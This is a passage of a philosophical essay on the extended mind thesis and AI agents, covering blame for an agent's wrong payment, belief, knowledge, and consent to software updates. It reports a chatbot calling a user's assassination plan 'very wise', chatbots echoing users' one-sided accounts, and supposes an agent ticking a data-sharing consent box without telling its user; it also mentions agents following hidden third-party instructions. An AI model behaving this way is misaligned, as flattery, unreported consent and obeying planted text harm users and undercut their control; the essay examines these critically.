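Of the six people in the table, Reko is the most like Mira. But his app wears down his will until he no longer makes his own decisions, whereas Mira can still choose freely, weigh reasons and act on them, even though she didn't do so for the payment. So she remains a moral agent, and at most she has an excuse for this one act.

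### Dividing blame within one person

Heinrichs (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Extended Minds*, argues that the extended mind thesis fits badly with how we normally assign blame. Supporters of the thesis explain a person's thinking partly by things around her, but we evaluate and blame the person as a whole. Heinrichs thinks that combining the two approaches has counterintuitive results, which AI makes visible but doesn't create. One of them is the "intrapersonal diffusion of responsibility" in the chapter's subtitle, meaning that responsibility spreads within a single person.

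Mira's payment shows how this could happen. If the agent is part of her mind, it contributed nearly everything to the payment. We could hold the whole of Mira responsible, although the part of her that can feel guilty did almost nothing. Or we could place most of the responsibility on the agent, but then we would be blaming a part of her that can't regret anything or make amends. Heinrichs takes such counterintuitive results as a reason to doubt the extended mind thesis.

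A defender can answer that ordinary minds have parts too. When a man forgets his daughter's birthday, we don't divide the blame between his memory and the rest of him. This reply works well for correcting mistakes, since Mira can fix the entry just as the father can write down the date. It works less well for blame, because a forgotten birthday may show that the father cares too little about his daughter, but the wrong account number doesn't show what Mira cares about.

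Doctors who use AI systems to help them decide on treatment face a related problem. In *Neuro-ProsthEthics*, edited by Heinrichs, Beck and Friedrich, the philosopher Marco Stier asks whether treating the doctor and the system as a single extended mind settles who is to blame for a mistake. Stier concludes that a gap in responsibility remains, and is pessimistic about closing it.

### The responsibility gap

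The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where a learning machine causes harm and no person has enough control over the machine to be responsible for it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. The developer can't predict what an agent will do. The user who gave it the task can't either, because it may make an error, make something up, or follow instructions that a third party has hidden in a text. So an agent could commit a crime for which nobody is responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that an agent may keep working after its owner dies, or that its owner may hide behind shell companies.

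The argument from unpredictability would excuse too many people. A woman who lets an untrained dog off the lead beside a playground can't predict which child it will knock over, if any, but she may still be to blame if it does, because she knows it could happen. A developer can likewise foresee that an agent which stores guessed account numbers may one day pay a stranger, but not which payment will go wrong. Blame depends on how obvious the risk was and how easily the person could have reduced it.

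A gap in responsibility may remain when everyone has taken reasonable care. That isn't obviously a disaster, since people also cause harm without being at fault, as when a careful driver skids on black ice. Somebody still has to bear the loss, but we can decide who without finding anyone to blame. *Artificial Intelligence in Extended Minds* gives the example of parents, who are liable for their children's actions, even those they had no control over. A later section covers how courts and statutes treat agents.

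The responsibility gap arose because nobody had enough control over the payment. Counting the agent as part of Mira would seem to close the gap, since the mistake would then always be somebody's, but it wouldn't give her any more control.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may have little control over his car when he crashes, but we blame him because he had control when he started drinking. Philosophers call this tracing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, responsibility is derivative when a person doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility at the time of the act but did meet them at some suitable earlier time.

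When a person lacks knowledge, we can often trace the ignorance to what the philosopher Holly Smith calls a benighting act, an act or omission that leaves someone ignorant later on. John's might be throwing away the gym's instruction booklet unread. On the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is to blame for his ignorance only if:

1. he had direct control over the benighting act;
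2. it caused his ignorance;
3. it was wrong, all things considered;
4. he was to blame for it.

Mira's most obvious candidate is her decision to let the agent make ordinary payments without asking. She had direct control over that decision, but it may not have caused her ignorance. If the agent had shown her the builder's name, the amount and the account number, she would probably have approved the payment anyway, because she didn't know the right number. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which covers two studies of people working with AI agents, suggests that such approvals are common. Participants described accepting the agent's work under time pressure and relying on its final output. The paper concludes that leaving final approval to the user isn't enough for meaningful responsibility, and that agents should help users understand the decisions that matter.

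An omission is a better candidate. Mira never told the agent to ask her about any account it hadn't paid before and to show her where the number came from. If she had seen the old email, she might have noticed that it had nothing to do with the builder. Whether this omission was wrong depends partly on how much she should have foreseen. Some philosophers think a person must foresee the specific kind of event that happened, while others think a more general belief is enough, such as that somebody could be harmed. Mira surely knew that an automatic payment can go wrong. She probably never imagined that the agent would put a stranger's account under the builder's name, and it had made no mistakes that she knew of in two years.

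Some philosophers would excuse her completely. They think a person is to blame for a benighting act only if she knew at the time that it was wrong. If she didn't, we have to look for a still earlier act that explains that ignorance, and so on. This search may never reach a moment when she knowingly did wrong, so their argument would excuse many people we now blame.

*Tracing the Epistemic Condition* considers whether we could appeal to recklessness or negligence instead of tracing. We might then say that Mira set up her agent carelessly, if she did, and that its error was the risk she took in doing so. That seems closer to what we would ordinarily say about someone who gives an assistant access to her bank account without instructions.

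Tracing also explains responsibility for words less well than responsibility for money. Stephen Rainey, in the collection edited by Heinrichs and colleagues, argues that tracing isn't enough for speech that a person produces through a neural device, because it doesn't address what she says. The same is true of an agent's emails. If Mira's agent had insulted the builder overnight, we could trace the harm to her decision to let it write to people, but that wouldn't show that she meant the insult.

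Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, put less weight on blame. Their example is the head of a research group whose "Secretary Agent" sorts her messages, drafts replies and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She can't check each one without losing the benefit of having the agent. She should therefore decide beforehand which rules and values it must follow and when it must ask her, then review what it did and revise the rules. If something goes wrong, Baum and colleagues hold her answerable even if she is not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. Being answerable means, roughly, that she owes the people affected an account of her reasons.

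This suits Mira's case better than blame does. The builder can fairly ask why she let a program send 4,000 euros to an account that nobody had checked, and she can't reply that it has nothing to do with her. But this holds only if she had a real opportunity to prevent the payment. If her agent had no setting for new accounts, or the developer had hidden it three menus deep, the builder should ask the developer instead.

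### Mira's payment under three classifications

None of this reasoning about precautions depended on whether the agent is part of Mira. That encourages a deflationary view, on which the practical questions stay the same however we classify an agent. Telakivi and colleagues say that Clowes and colleagues hold this view about the biggest open questions on responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation, which "do not change at all". But Clowes and colleagues think only that some ethical concerns, such as privacy, remain either way, and they use Janet to argue that the choice of classification has important consequences.

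Other writers come closer to the deflationary view. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that anyone who systematically disrupts a system that a person reasons with owes a proportionate justification, even if the system is only a prop for her thinking. Charles Rathkopf, another contributor to the collection by Heinrichs and colleagues, thinks we should judge actions taken through a brain-computer interface much as we judge actions taken with any complex tool.

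If the agent is part of Mira, she made the mistake, much as people do when they misremember a number. But if the stored entry was her belief, the belief was false, and a false belief can excuse a person, as John's did. She is therefore no more to blame than she would be for an honest mistake. The developer has in effect worked on her mind, and is responsible for doing it badly.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) defends something closer to the tool reading. It argues that agentic AI is human agency delegated through a computer, so responsibility stays with humans. This doesn't settle which human is responsible. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that we already divide responsibility for cars by role. The maker answers for the car's technical safety, the driver for the driving and the mechanic for the maintenance. On this model, the developer answers for a design that stores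 a guess as if it were a fact, and Mira answers for how she set the agent up.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the providers' terms of service it examined treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, so the user is responsible however much the agent did by itself. Under such terms, Mira would be responsible for paying a stranger even though she never intended to. This resembles the extended mind thesis, but the providers don't rely on any theory of mind. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, regard legal intent as a device for allocating blame and managing risk, so on their view the law need not look for an inner state here either.

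If the agent is a separate party, Mira is like an employer whose assistant copied down the wrong number. We could blame a human assistant, but we usually think that only a person can be responsible, and few people think an AI agent is a person. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does give the agent a responsibility to shield its user from harm, but leaves the user with the final responsibility for using the service at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies may use this reading to evade blame by attributing failures to their "agent". The reading is also hard to apply when several people deal with the same agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether the owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent should be responsible in that case.

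| | Part of Mira | Tool | Separate party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the mistake? | Mira, as in a slip of memory | Whoever designed or used the tool badly | The agent, which can't bear blame |
| What does Mira answer for? | The payment, with the excuse of an honest mistake | How she set up and used the agent | Her choice of agent and her supervision of it |
| What does the developer answer for? | Bad work on her mind | A faulty product | Supplying an unreliable assistant |
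| What does Mira owe the builder? | 4,000 euros and an explanation | 4,000 euros and an explanation | 4,000 euros and an explanation |

Most of what has to happen next is the same under all three readings. Mira must pay the builder, try to recover the money and correct the entry. The stranger should send the money back. Nobody should blame Mira as if she had chosen to pay the wrong person, and the developer must answer for the mistake if it could have foreseen this kind of mistake and easily prevented it.

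These views disagree when the agent's notes contain something Mira herself doesn't know. Suppose the builder had emailed in March to say his old account was closed, and the agent recorded this but paid into the old account anyway. If the notes are among Mira's beliefs, in a sense she knew the account was closed. She would resemble the babysitter in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example who forgets about a child's allergy and gives the child the wrong food. Many people would blame the babysitter because she had the information and failed to use it. If the agent is a tool or a separate party, Mira never had the information.

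So the deflationary view is not quite right, but cases like this weaken it less than one might expect. If Mira had read the email and dictated the note herself, she would once have known about the account, and on any of the three readings we could blame her for forgetting. The classification matters only if she never saw the email. But then she never endorsed the note either, so the argument for calling it her belief is at its weakest.

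## Does the user believe what the agent has stored?

When the agent paid the builder's bill, its memory store contained the wrong account number. Whether Mira believed the number was correct depends on what it takes to believe something one isn't thinking about.

### What we use beliefs for

We credit people with dispositional beliefs partly to predict what they will do. Clowes and colleagues point out that anyone who reads Otto's notebook while he sleeps can work out where he will go if he wants to visit the museum. Someone who reads Mira's notes could likewise work out where she will drive on her sister's birthday.

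We also criticise people for their beliefs. If Mira believes her builder is dishonest, we can ask for her reasons and tell her they are bad. It makes less sense to ask her to defend a sentence in a file she has never opened.

Lying depends on belief too, since a liar says what she believes to be false. Suppose the agent has noted, from an email Mira hasn't read, that the builder is coming on Thursday. A neighbour asks whether he is coming this week, and Mira says no. If the note is one of her beliefs, she has said the opposite of what she believes, but nobody would call her a liar. A supporter of the extended mind can reply that someone who briefly forgets an appointment and says she is free isn't lying either. Still, Clark and Chalmers accept that such answers matter. The contents of their Filofax, a paper organiser, would count less clearly as their beliefs if they sometimes said "I don't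 know" without checking it.

Negligence can also depend on belief, as it did when the agent had noted that the builder's old account was closed. Most philosophers think that a person can't know something without believing it, so whether Mira knows what is in her notes depends partly on whether she believes it.

### Four kinds of entry

According to *Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries* (2020), whether our minds extend beyond the body depends on whether anything outside it plays the role that beliefs play. The extended view is that some records do, while the embedded view is that records are only sources from which a person forms beliefs.

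On a third view, a belief is a pattern of behaviour. Someone believes that the museum is on 53rd Street if she tends to walk there when she wants to see it, gives that address to others, and would be surprised to find a car park on the site. This view doesn't require a stored sentence anywhere. It also allows for in-between cases, in which a person fits only part of the pattern.

These views give different results for four entries in Mira's store:

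- She dictated her sister's address.
- The agent saw her move four afternoon meetings to the morning and inferred that she works best before noon. It asked her, and she agreed.
- It inferred the builder's account number, which she never saw.
- She dictated her friend Jonas's address in Mill Lane. Overnight, a software update merged that entry with an old email, and it now contains his previous address in Harbour Street.

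| Entry | Extended view | Embedded view | Pattern of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister's address | She believes it. | She believes it only if she also remembers it. | She largely believes it. |
| Works best before noon | She believes it if her approval counts as endorsement. | She believed it when she approved it, and may have forgotten since. | She believes it if she plans her days that way. |
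| Builder's account number | She believes it only if past endorsement is not required. | She doesn't believe it. | She hardly fits the pattern at all. |
| Jonas's changed address | She believes the new address only if past endorsement is not required. | Her beliefs did not change overnight. | She fits part of the pattern for each address. |

Mira's approval of an entry may not settle whether she believes it. Past endorsement requires that an entry be there *because* the person endorsed it. An inference that her agent saves only after she agrees meets this condition, but if the agent saves it first and keeps it unless she objects, her approval came too late to explain why it is there. And if she approves the entry but keeps booking afternoons, her behaviour is evidence that she never quite believed it.

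On the embedded view, Mira did not believe the account number, and this is the most natural answer. If the builder's accountant had called, she would have read the number out, and from then on she would have believed it on any of the three views. But before the payment she had no expectations about the number and wouldn't have been surprised to see a different one.

Mira believed that the agent had the right details for the builder. Clark rejects this kind of description for Otto, but it fits Mira, who let the agent make ordinary payments because it had always got things right. Her belief in its reliability explains why she let this payment happen, so we don't need to suppose she also had a belief about the number.

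The changed address is a harder case for the extended view. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) retells Robert Clowes's example of "Cloud-Otto", who keeps a list of his favourite places in New York in an app. After the company upgrades the app, his free subscription gives him a general top ten instead of his own list. He visits those places without noticing the difference.

Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe new information that someone slipped into his notebook, but they don't answer. If belief doesn't require past endorsement, Mira went to bed believing Jonas lived in Mill Lane and woke up believing he lived in Harbour Street, although she had learned nothing. If it does, she lost her belief overnight and didn't gain a new one. Both results are possible, because people's memories also change without their noticing. But if Mira still pictures Jonas's front door in Mill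 Lane, the simplest description is that she believes he lives there and that her agent is about to mislead her.

### When her memory and her agent disagree

Suppose Mira remembers that her dentist's appointment is on Tuesday, but the agent's entry is for Thursday. If someone asked her at breakfast, she would say Tuesday. But she always checks with the agent before setting out, so she would go on Thursday.

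On the embedded view, she believes it is on Tuesday until she checks. On the extended view, she may believe both that it is on Tuesday and that it is on Thursday. People often hold contradictory beliefs without noticing, as when someone promises to be at two parties on the same evening, so this isn't absurd. If belief is a pattern of behaviour, she is somewhere between the two beliefs, because she says it is on Tuesday but acts as if it is on Thursday.

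One possible test is which source the user defers to when her memory conflicts with the agent's record. If she would say "I must have misremembered" as soon as she saw the entry, she relies on the record more than on her own memory when deciding what to do. This supports the extended view only slightly, because we also defer to a dentist's receptionist about appointments without thinking that the receptionist's diary contains our beliefs.

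A more important difference is that a person's beliefs adjust to one another. When Mira's sister phones to say she has moved to the coast, Mira at once expects a longer drive and stops expecting to meet the old neighbours. The agent's entry stays the same unless someone tells the agent about the move or it reads about it. An agent that reads Mira's email may do better than a notebook, since it can correct the entry by itself, but it can't do so when Mira hears the news in a conversation in the garden. An entry that often lags behind what Mira has learned plays the role of a belief badly, even if she would trust it when she looked.

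### When the agent acts on something she would reject

Mira's mother once sent a polite thank-you note for some lilies, and the agent recorded that she likes them. Mira knows that her mother can't stand lilies, but the agent orders them for her mother's birthday. If Mira had seen the entry, she would have immediately said it was wrong.

The extended view doesn't imply that Mira believed this entry, because she would not have endorsed it on retrieval. The account number is different because she would have accepted it. Her sister could fairly complain that Mira left the flowers to the agent, but not that Mira thinks their mother likes lilies.

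*The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* challenges this use of endorsement with the example of a man named Dotto. When he sees a face, the right name always comes to mind, but he never trusts it. If information has to be endorsed automatically to be part of a person's mind, Dotto's memory for names seems not to be part of his mind.

The best answer is that a memory can be part of a mind without being a belief. Dotto remembers that the woman at the door is called Ana, in that his memory has kept her name, but he doesn't believe it until he checks. So a defender could say that the entry about lilies belongs to Mira's extended memory but isn't one of her beliefs.

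People sometimes act against what they say, as when a man insists that a glass walkway is safe but still grips the rail. Some would say that part of him believes it is dangerous, because of how he acts. Mira did nothing that would similarly suggest part of her believes her mother likes lilies, since the agent chose and ordered the flowers.

### Belief and knowledge

Even if an entry is one of Mira's beliefs, she may not *know* it. The entry gave the wrong number for the builder, and nobody can know what is false, so she never knew it. If the agent had guessed correctly, and Mira had read the number and accepted it, her belief would have been true, but we could still ask whether she knew the number or had only been lucky.

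Philosophers who call themselves process reliabilists hold that knowledge is a true belief formed by a process that mostly produces true ones. Palermos, in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*, discusses two cases that make this look too simple:

1. Hercules tosses a coin to form beliefs about the weather. He is always right, because Zeus changes the weather to match the coin.
2. A man has a rare brain lesion whose only relevant effect is to make him believe that he has a brain lesion.

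Both processes are perfectly reliable, but neither man seems to gain knowledge from his. Hercules's beliefs are true because the world changes to fit them, when they should change to fit the world. The second man's belief comes from a process that fits so poorly with the rest of his thinking that, from his own point of view, he has no right to trust it.

Palermos concludes that the process must be integrated into the person's cognitive character, roughly the connected set of abilities she uses to form beliefs. She then doesn't need to be able to give reasons for each belief. If she is trying to believe what is true, she only needs to have no doubts, as long as she would notice if something were wrong. Palermos thinks that devices, and even other people, can be part of someone's cognitive character.

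Duncan Pritchard also requires integration. According to *Extended Epistemology*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his account demands only an exercise of cognitive ability, not intellectual virtue, so a child could gain knowledge by looking through night-vision glasses. Carter and Kallestrup write in *Varieties of Cognitive Integration* that without the right requirements, people who use devices might enjoy "an untoward explosion of knowledge". Their own account of integration is meant to serve both the theory of mind and the theory of knowledge.

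The address Mira dictated could meet Palermos's requirement. She has used it for two years, she knows roughly where the street is, and she would notice if the agent gave her an address in another city.

The account number would fail the test even if it were correct, because one string of digits looks much like another to her and she would not notice a mistake. Her lack of doubt means little, since a wrong number would give her no reason to doubt it until the builder asked where his money was. For the same reason, her two years without known errors are weaker evidence than they seem.

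Mira might still know an account number that the agent inferred, even if she had never checked it herself. Suppose the agent compared each new number with the builder's earlier invoices and warned her about any mismatch. Mistakes would then come to her attention, and she could know the number much as a driver can know there is petrol in the tank because the warning light is off. A sceptic could reply that the agent notices the mistakes, not Mira. On Palermos's account that need not matter if the agent is part of her cognitive character, but this assumes the claim we set out to test. A safer reply is that the warning reaches Mira and she can act on it.

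A software update can undo this. Mira learned when to trust the old version by using it, and her confidence carries over to the new version whether or not it is justified. So an agent's record can meet the requirement, but we have to judge whether it does for each kind of entry, and again after major changes.

Wheeler discusses a related view, that knowledge requires a kind of credit for believing truly through one's own abilities. Mira may deserve this credit for an address she recorded carefully, but she seems to deserve none for the agent's lucky guess.

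### Delusions shared with a chatbot

Osler argues that false beliefs, too, can extend across a person and an AI system. In one example, "LLM-Otto" asks a chatbot that has a memory to list his favourite places in New York, and the list includes a museum that doesn't exist. The chatbot might also show him a generated picture of himself there. Osler thinks the error then belongs to Otto's remembering as a whole, and is not just false information he has received.

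In a real and more striking case from December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told "Sarai", his companion on the chatbot app Replika, that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and told him he was well trained. On Christmas Day he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and police arrested him there. Clinicians judged that he had psychosis, and a court later sentenced him for treason.

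Osler describes Chail's delusions as distributed across him and the chatbot. In this account, the chatbot helped him store and develop his plans, as a journal might, but it also responded like another person who shared his view of the world. Psychiatrists have long observed that people often don't act on their delusions. Osler speculates that the chatbot's agreement helped Chail act on his by making a private belief feel shared.

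If Osler is right, it matters a good deal whose belief it was. Chail brought the central false belief himself, so correcting individual errors wouldn't be enough. Treating the chatbot as a source of false statements would also miss the exchange that kept the delusion going.

The strongest objection is that Chail's belief was already in his head. Otto needs his notebook because his brain has lost the address, whereas Chail didn't need to consult his phone to know what he thought he was. When a police officer questioned him in the castle grounds, he said he was there to kill the Queen. The chatbot may have strengthened that belief, or helped to form it, without being part of it. Embedded cognition can explain the whole case that way.

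Osler could answer that distributed cognition comes in degrees and doesn't require the brain to lack anything. When a long-married couple recall a holiday, each adds details the other has forgotten, and they reconstruct the memory together. But this answer supports extended cognition better than the extended mind thesis. It suggests that the *process* of working out the plan was shared, but not necessarily the resulting *belief*.

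In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue that treating delusions simply as false beliefs is superficial, because psychosis changes a person's whole sense of what is real and shared with others. They add that a chatbot has no perspective of its own. It could therefore supply the agreement that makes a delusion feel shared when no one else shares it.

It is also uncertain whether chatbots cause psychosis. Nielsen and Osler found only anecdotes, case reports and commentaries, and they suspect that chatbots mostly aggravate existing problems. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) likewise treats a causal link as unproven. Osler accepts that readers who reject distributed cognition can still take the practical warning seriously, which suggests that the warning doesn't depend on whose belief it is.

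The warning applies to less dramatic beliefs too. Osler points out that a chatbot depends heavily on what people tell it about their own lives, so someone can easily get it to agree that she was the reasonable one in a family argument. A persistent agent can also store her version. If Mira complains one evening that the builder never listens, the agent may note that he is a poor communicator. Months later she asks what he is like to work with, and the answer seems to confirm her impression, although the agent's only evidence is her complaint.

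## Consent to changes in an agent, and consent given by one

Mira can correct the agent's note about her builder whenever she likes. The developer can also change the note, perhaps without asking her. If the notes are part of her mind, changing them alters her mind, and we would expect the developer to get her permission first.

A separate question is whether the agent can consent for Mira. When she has to accept a website's terms, the agent may click "I agree" for her. Someone could think that others need her consent before they change the agent, and still deny that the agent can consent to anything on her behalf.

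### Updates as changes to a brain

Vold and Hernández-Orallo argue that an AI extender's software and hardware become part of the user's mind, so the manufacturer needs informed consent before it updates the extender, discontinues it or looks at its data. On a strict reading of the extended mind thesis, they say, modifying an extender is like modifying the brain. They also want the rules for extenders to be at least as strict as those for drugs.

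One imagined user is Helen, who is 80 and has Alzheimer's disease. She wears glasses that label the objects around her, warn her of hazards and recognise her family's faces. If an overnight update broke the face recognition, she might not know her grandson. We would be outraged if a surgeon caused the same loss without asking her.

Requiring consent to *discontinue* an extender is more demanding, because it gives every user a veto. Clowes and colleagues imagine a company that tests a memory app on a few people with Alzheimer's disease, who come to depend on it. The company then redesigns the app for millions of others and can't afford to maintain the prototype. The loss to the first users may be acceptable if we judge by total benefit, but not if people have a right to keep their minds intact.

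A promise of maintenance, made before the trial, would prevent much of this trouble. But a post on a BMJ blog reports that the consent process for brain implant trials usually leaves out maintenance after the trial. Sponsors have no legal duty to provide it unless the trial agreement requires it. These patients want software updates, but nobody has to supply them.

### Tampering as assault

In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), Palermos returns to an argument that he and Adam Carter made in 2016. He thinks that if a woman and her laptop continuously affect each other while she works something out, the laptop may be part of her mind. Smashing it or infecting it with malware could then literally be assault, although we normally call this damage to property. The requirement of continuous interaction in both directions excludes her desk and her lamp. Palermos concedes that changing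 the law in this way would be highly contentious, and that it is hard to decide which devices count.

Under the legal doctrine of extended personality, interfering with an object closely connected to someone's body can already count as interfering with the person. In a Texas case from 1967, a hotel employee snatched a plate from a guest's hand without touching him, and the court treated this as battery.

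Chatterjee (2026), in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, proposes extending the doctrine, which covers things like clothing and eyeglasses, to objects that function as part of a person's thinking. Damaging Otto's notebook would then resemble battery or false imprisonment. Using its information without permission would be more than an invasion of privacy, because it would resemble coercion, compelled speech or self-incrimination.

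The comparison with clothing suits a notebook better than an agent. Snatching a plate from a man's hand insults him even if the plate is worthless, because he is holding it. Mira's memory store may be on a distant server, and she might not discover for weeks that somebody had deleted an entry. If the deletion wrongs her as a person, it does so because her thinking depends on the entry, so it is more like drugging her than snatching a plate from her hand.

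Capriati (2026) discusses the book in which Palermos develops his view, and asks whether we are prepared to attach the same legal consequences to manipulating a mind through torture and through a device (*Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*). Palermos needn't accept that the legal consequences should be the same, since assault covers everything from a shove to a severe beating, and courts punish these differently.

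Capriati also observes that most of us would find it worse for someone to read our thoughts than our phones. The review suggests that this is because thoughts never quite fit into language, while whatever is on a phone is already text, images or sound. That can't be the whole explanation, because reading a diary can be a serious intrusion even though it is also in words. The difference is plainer for damage, because the developer may be able to restore Mira's notes from yesterday's backup, while her brain has no backup.

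### Planted and erased beliefs

Someone can also tamper with an agent without breaking anything. Carter (2020), in *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, describes two ways of violating a person's freedom of thought:

1. Acquisition manipulation causes her to have a belief or desire that is not autonomous. For Carter, it is enough that she acquired it in a way that bypassed her own faculties and that she can't easily give it up.
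2. Eradication manipulation causes her to lose an autonomous belief or desire, or blocks it from having its effect, again in a way that bypasses her faculties.

Carter illustrates them with a version of Otto who has asked for a brain implant that stores his calendar. The implant makes the cases vivid, but Carter thinks ordinary devices allow the same manipulation if minds extend to them.

| Case | What happens to Otto | Carter's verdict | A similar change for Mira |
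|---|---|---|---|
| Silent addition | An update adds public holidays to his stored dates without his knowledge. | Acquisition manipulation | The developer adds local opening hours to her notes. |
| Rushed consent | He has too little time to understand an update before accepting it. It keeps adding suggestions, and he loses track of which plans are his own. | Acquisition manipulation | She accepts new terms on her way out of the door, and sponsored events appear among her plans. |
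| Opaque deletion | An algorithm deletes entries it rates as unimportant, and he doesn't know how it chooses. | Eradication manipulation | A clean-up removes a friend's nut allergy. |
| Blocked insight | He knows how a new device suggests connections between his notes, but its suggestions stop him from having ideas of his own. | Eradication manipulation | Instant gift ideas leave her no time to think of one. |

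It isn't clear that the silent addition leaves Otto stuck with a belief in the way Carter's condition requires, since he could presumably give up a belief about a public holiday as soon as he saw the shops open. The rushed consent is a better example, because Otto can hardly reject the planted plans if he can't tell them from his own. It also shows that agreeing to an update isn't enough if the company gave the person no real chance to understand it.

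The argument against opaque deletion may also count against ordinary forgetting. People don't understand how their brains discard details, yet forgetting last year's weather doesn't reduce anyone's freedom of thought. Carter could reply that no company designed human forgetting. That seems right, but then the objection is to someone else controlling what a person forgets, and deletion under rules she had chosen would be acceptable even if she never saw it at work.

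### Corrections nobody would refuse

Carter's cases suggest the simple rule that nobody may change an extended mind without the person's express prior consent. Clowes and colleagues test this rule with an app that provides facts about women's basketball. The manufacturer finds and fixes a bug that makes the app give some wrong answers. If the app is part of the user's mind, the manufacturer has changed what she believes without asking her. Yet she relied on the app because she wanted true answers, and leaving the bug alone seems at least as bad as fixing it.

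The manufacturer could notify her first, but it would have to know who she is and how to reach her, and the best protection for her privacy may be for it to know neither.

Sometimes a user can hardly refuse a change. Many apps depend on other companies' services, and when those services change, an app that doesn't change with them may stop working. Clowes and colleagues conclude that consent is then somewhat moot. Security updates raise another problem, because installing one may disrupt how the user thinks with the app, but withholding it leaves her open to attack.

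The simple rule gives its strangest result when one person is part of another's mind, a possibility Clark and Chalmers allow. If a husband's memory holds some of his wife's beliefs, he would need her consent to change his own mind. Clowes and colleagues point out that her freedom of thought would then conflict with his. Most people believe an agent has no freedom of thought to protect, so this case doesn't help a developer.

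Consent in advance can cover many of the other changes. Carter says in a footnote that the silent addition would be different if Otto had arranged beforehand for an update to insert the holidays, because he would then have used his own faculties. Mira could likewise agree, when she sets up her agent, that the developer may fix errors and close security holes but may not add advertising to her notes. The developer then wouldn't need to tell her about every repair.

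Advance consent only works if it has limits. Permission to "improve accuracy" would cover the bug fix, but a developer might also cite it to justify the update that replaced Jonas's current address with his old one. Mira would have welcomed a correct repair and objected to the botched one, although the developer meant well both times. Advance consent can justify attempting a repair, but it doesn't excuse careless work, just as a patient's consent to an operation doesn't excuse a surgeon's carelessness.

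### Who may read the record

Palermos also thinks that the information in devices that extend our minds may deserve as much protection as the contents of our brains. He suggests that the law could forbid others to access it under any circumstances, or that companies could encrypt it so that it is practically inaccessible, whatever the law demanded. Clowes and colleagues call this the "For My Eyes Only" principle, which means that only the person whose mind the device extends may read the information in it.

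The principle achieves little for a public database such as DBpedia, which anyone can already read. It could also keep police from evidence of serious crimes, and Palermos himself mentions a planned terrorist attack. *Equivocation and Impracticality in Spyridon Palermos’ “Data, Metadata, Mental Data?”* (2023) argues that the police should be able to read such data with a warrant. It adds that many people would accept a lawful search even of a brain, if that were possible, for evidence of something as terrible as child abuse. Someone who rejects brain searches could still accept warrants for devices, but would then have to give up the claim that the two deserve equal protection. Courts have already dealt with access to people's conversations with AI, as a later section describes.

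Agents create a further difficulty, because an agent has to process Mira's notes to use them. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the notes go there each time she asks about them. The developer can forbid its staff to read the notes, but Mira could keep them entirely to herself only if the model ran on her own computer.

Clowes and colleagues think the principle could even increase surveillance. A cloud company that wanted to respect its customers' minds would first have to find out which files meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions, and to do that it would have to watch how each customer uses their files.

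A legislator could avoid the problem by protecting a whole class of records without checking whose mind they belong to. In *Why Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act Needs “Mental Data”*, White and Skorburg (2023) argue along these lines about a 2022 Canadian bill that sorted AI systems by the harm they could do. They wanted the bill to treat certain dieting apps as high-impact, because the time and place of meals can reveal bingeing, fasting and the user's state of mind, and because the apps can become part of how people control themselves.

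They answer the worry that "mental data" is too disputed to use in legislation by comparing it to sentience. Philosophers disagree about sentience too, yet British law came to protect octopuses and crabs after a report judged it reasonable to regard them as sentient. Protecting every personal memory store would include many that are no part of anyone's mind, but that is a small drawback, and nobody would need to watch Mira to find out whether she is like Otto.

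Restricting who may read a record doesn't restrict what else a company may do with it. Clowes and colleagues imagine a firm, Mass Analytica, that removes its users' names as promised, trains a system on their data to predict who is open to political influence, and then uses the system on some of the same people. No employee has to read anyone's notes for this to happen, so Mira would need a say over how her data is used as well as who can read it.

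### Five rights over the software

The legal argument that a brain implant's AI can become part of a patient has a striking consequence for ownership. Nobody can own a person, so nobody can own a part of one. A manufacturer that still owns the device until the patient finishes paying would lose it, and would also lose some of its rights in the copy of the software that runs on it. The patient would have five rights:

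1. to use the code;
2. to access it;
3. to alter it and add to it;
4. to access the data that the software reads out;
5. to control what happens to that data and who receives it.

She couldn't sign these rights away in a licence agreement, because a person's freedom from being owned by others is inalienable. The manufacturer could still forbid her to make copies, since that wouldn't restrict what she may do with herself.

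The author proposed these rights for devices inside the body, and the first three fit Mira's agent badly. An implant runs its own copy of the software, whereas her agent may use a model that also answers thousands of other people. If she altered that model, she would alter their agents too. The last two rights suit her memory store much better, because it concerns her and serves nobody else. They would also give her some protection against Mass Analytica. They don't depend on the extended mind thesis, since one might want people to control such intimate records whether or not the records are parts of them.

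### What valid consent requires

Suppose Mira asks her agent to book an appointment at a clinic. The booking form has a box that lets the clinic share her medical records with a research company. The agent ticks it and tells her that she has an appointment on Monday.

In medicine, consent is usually considered valid only if it meets three conditions. The patient must have adequate *information* about what will happen, the risks and the alternatives. She must have the *capacity* to understand this information and use it to decide. Her decision must also be *voluntary*, made without force or manipulation.

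Mira had the capacity to decide about her records but never used it, because she didn't know there was anything to decide. The agent had the text of the form, but she hadn't endorsed that text or even seen it. So on the most plausible versions of the extended mind thesis, she lacked the information even if the agent is part of her mind.

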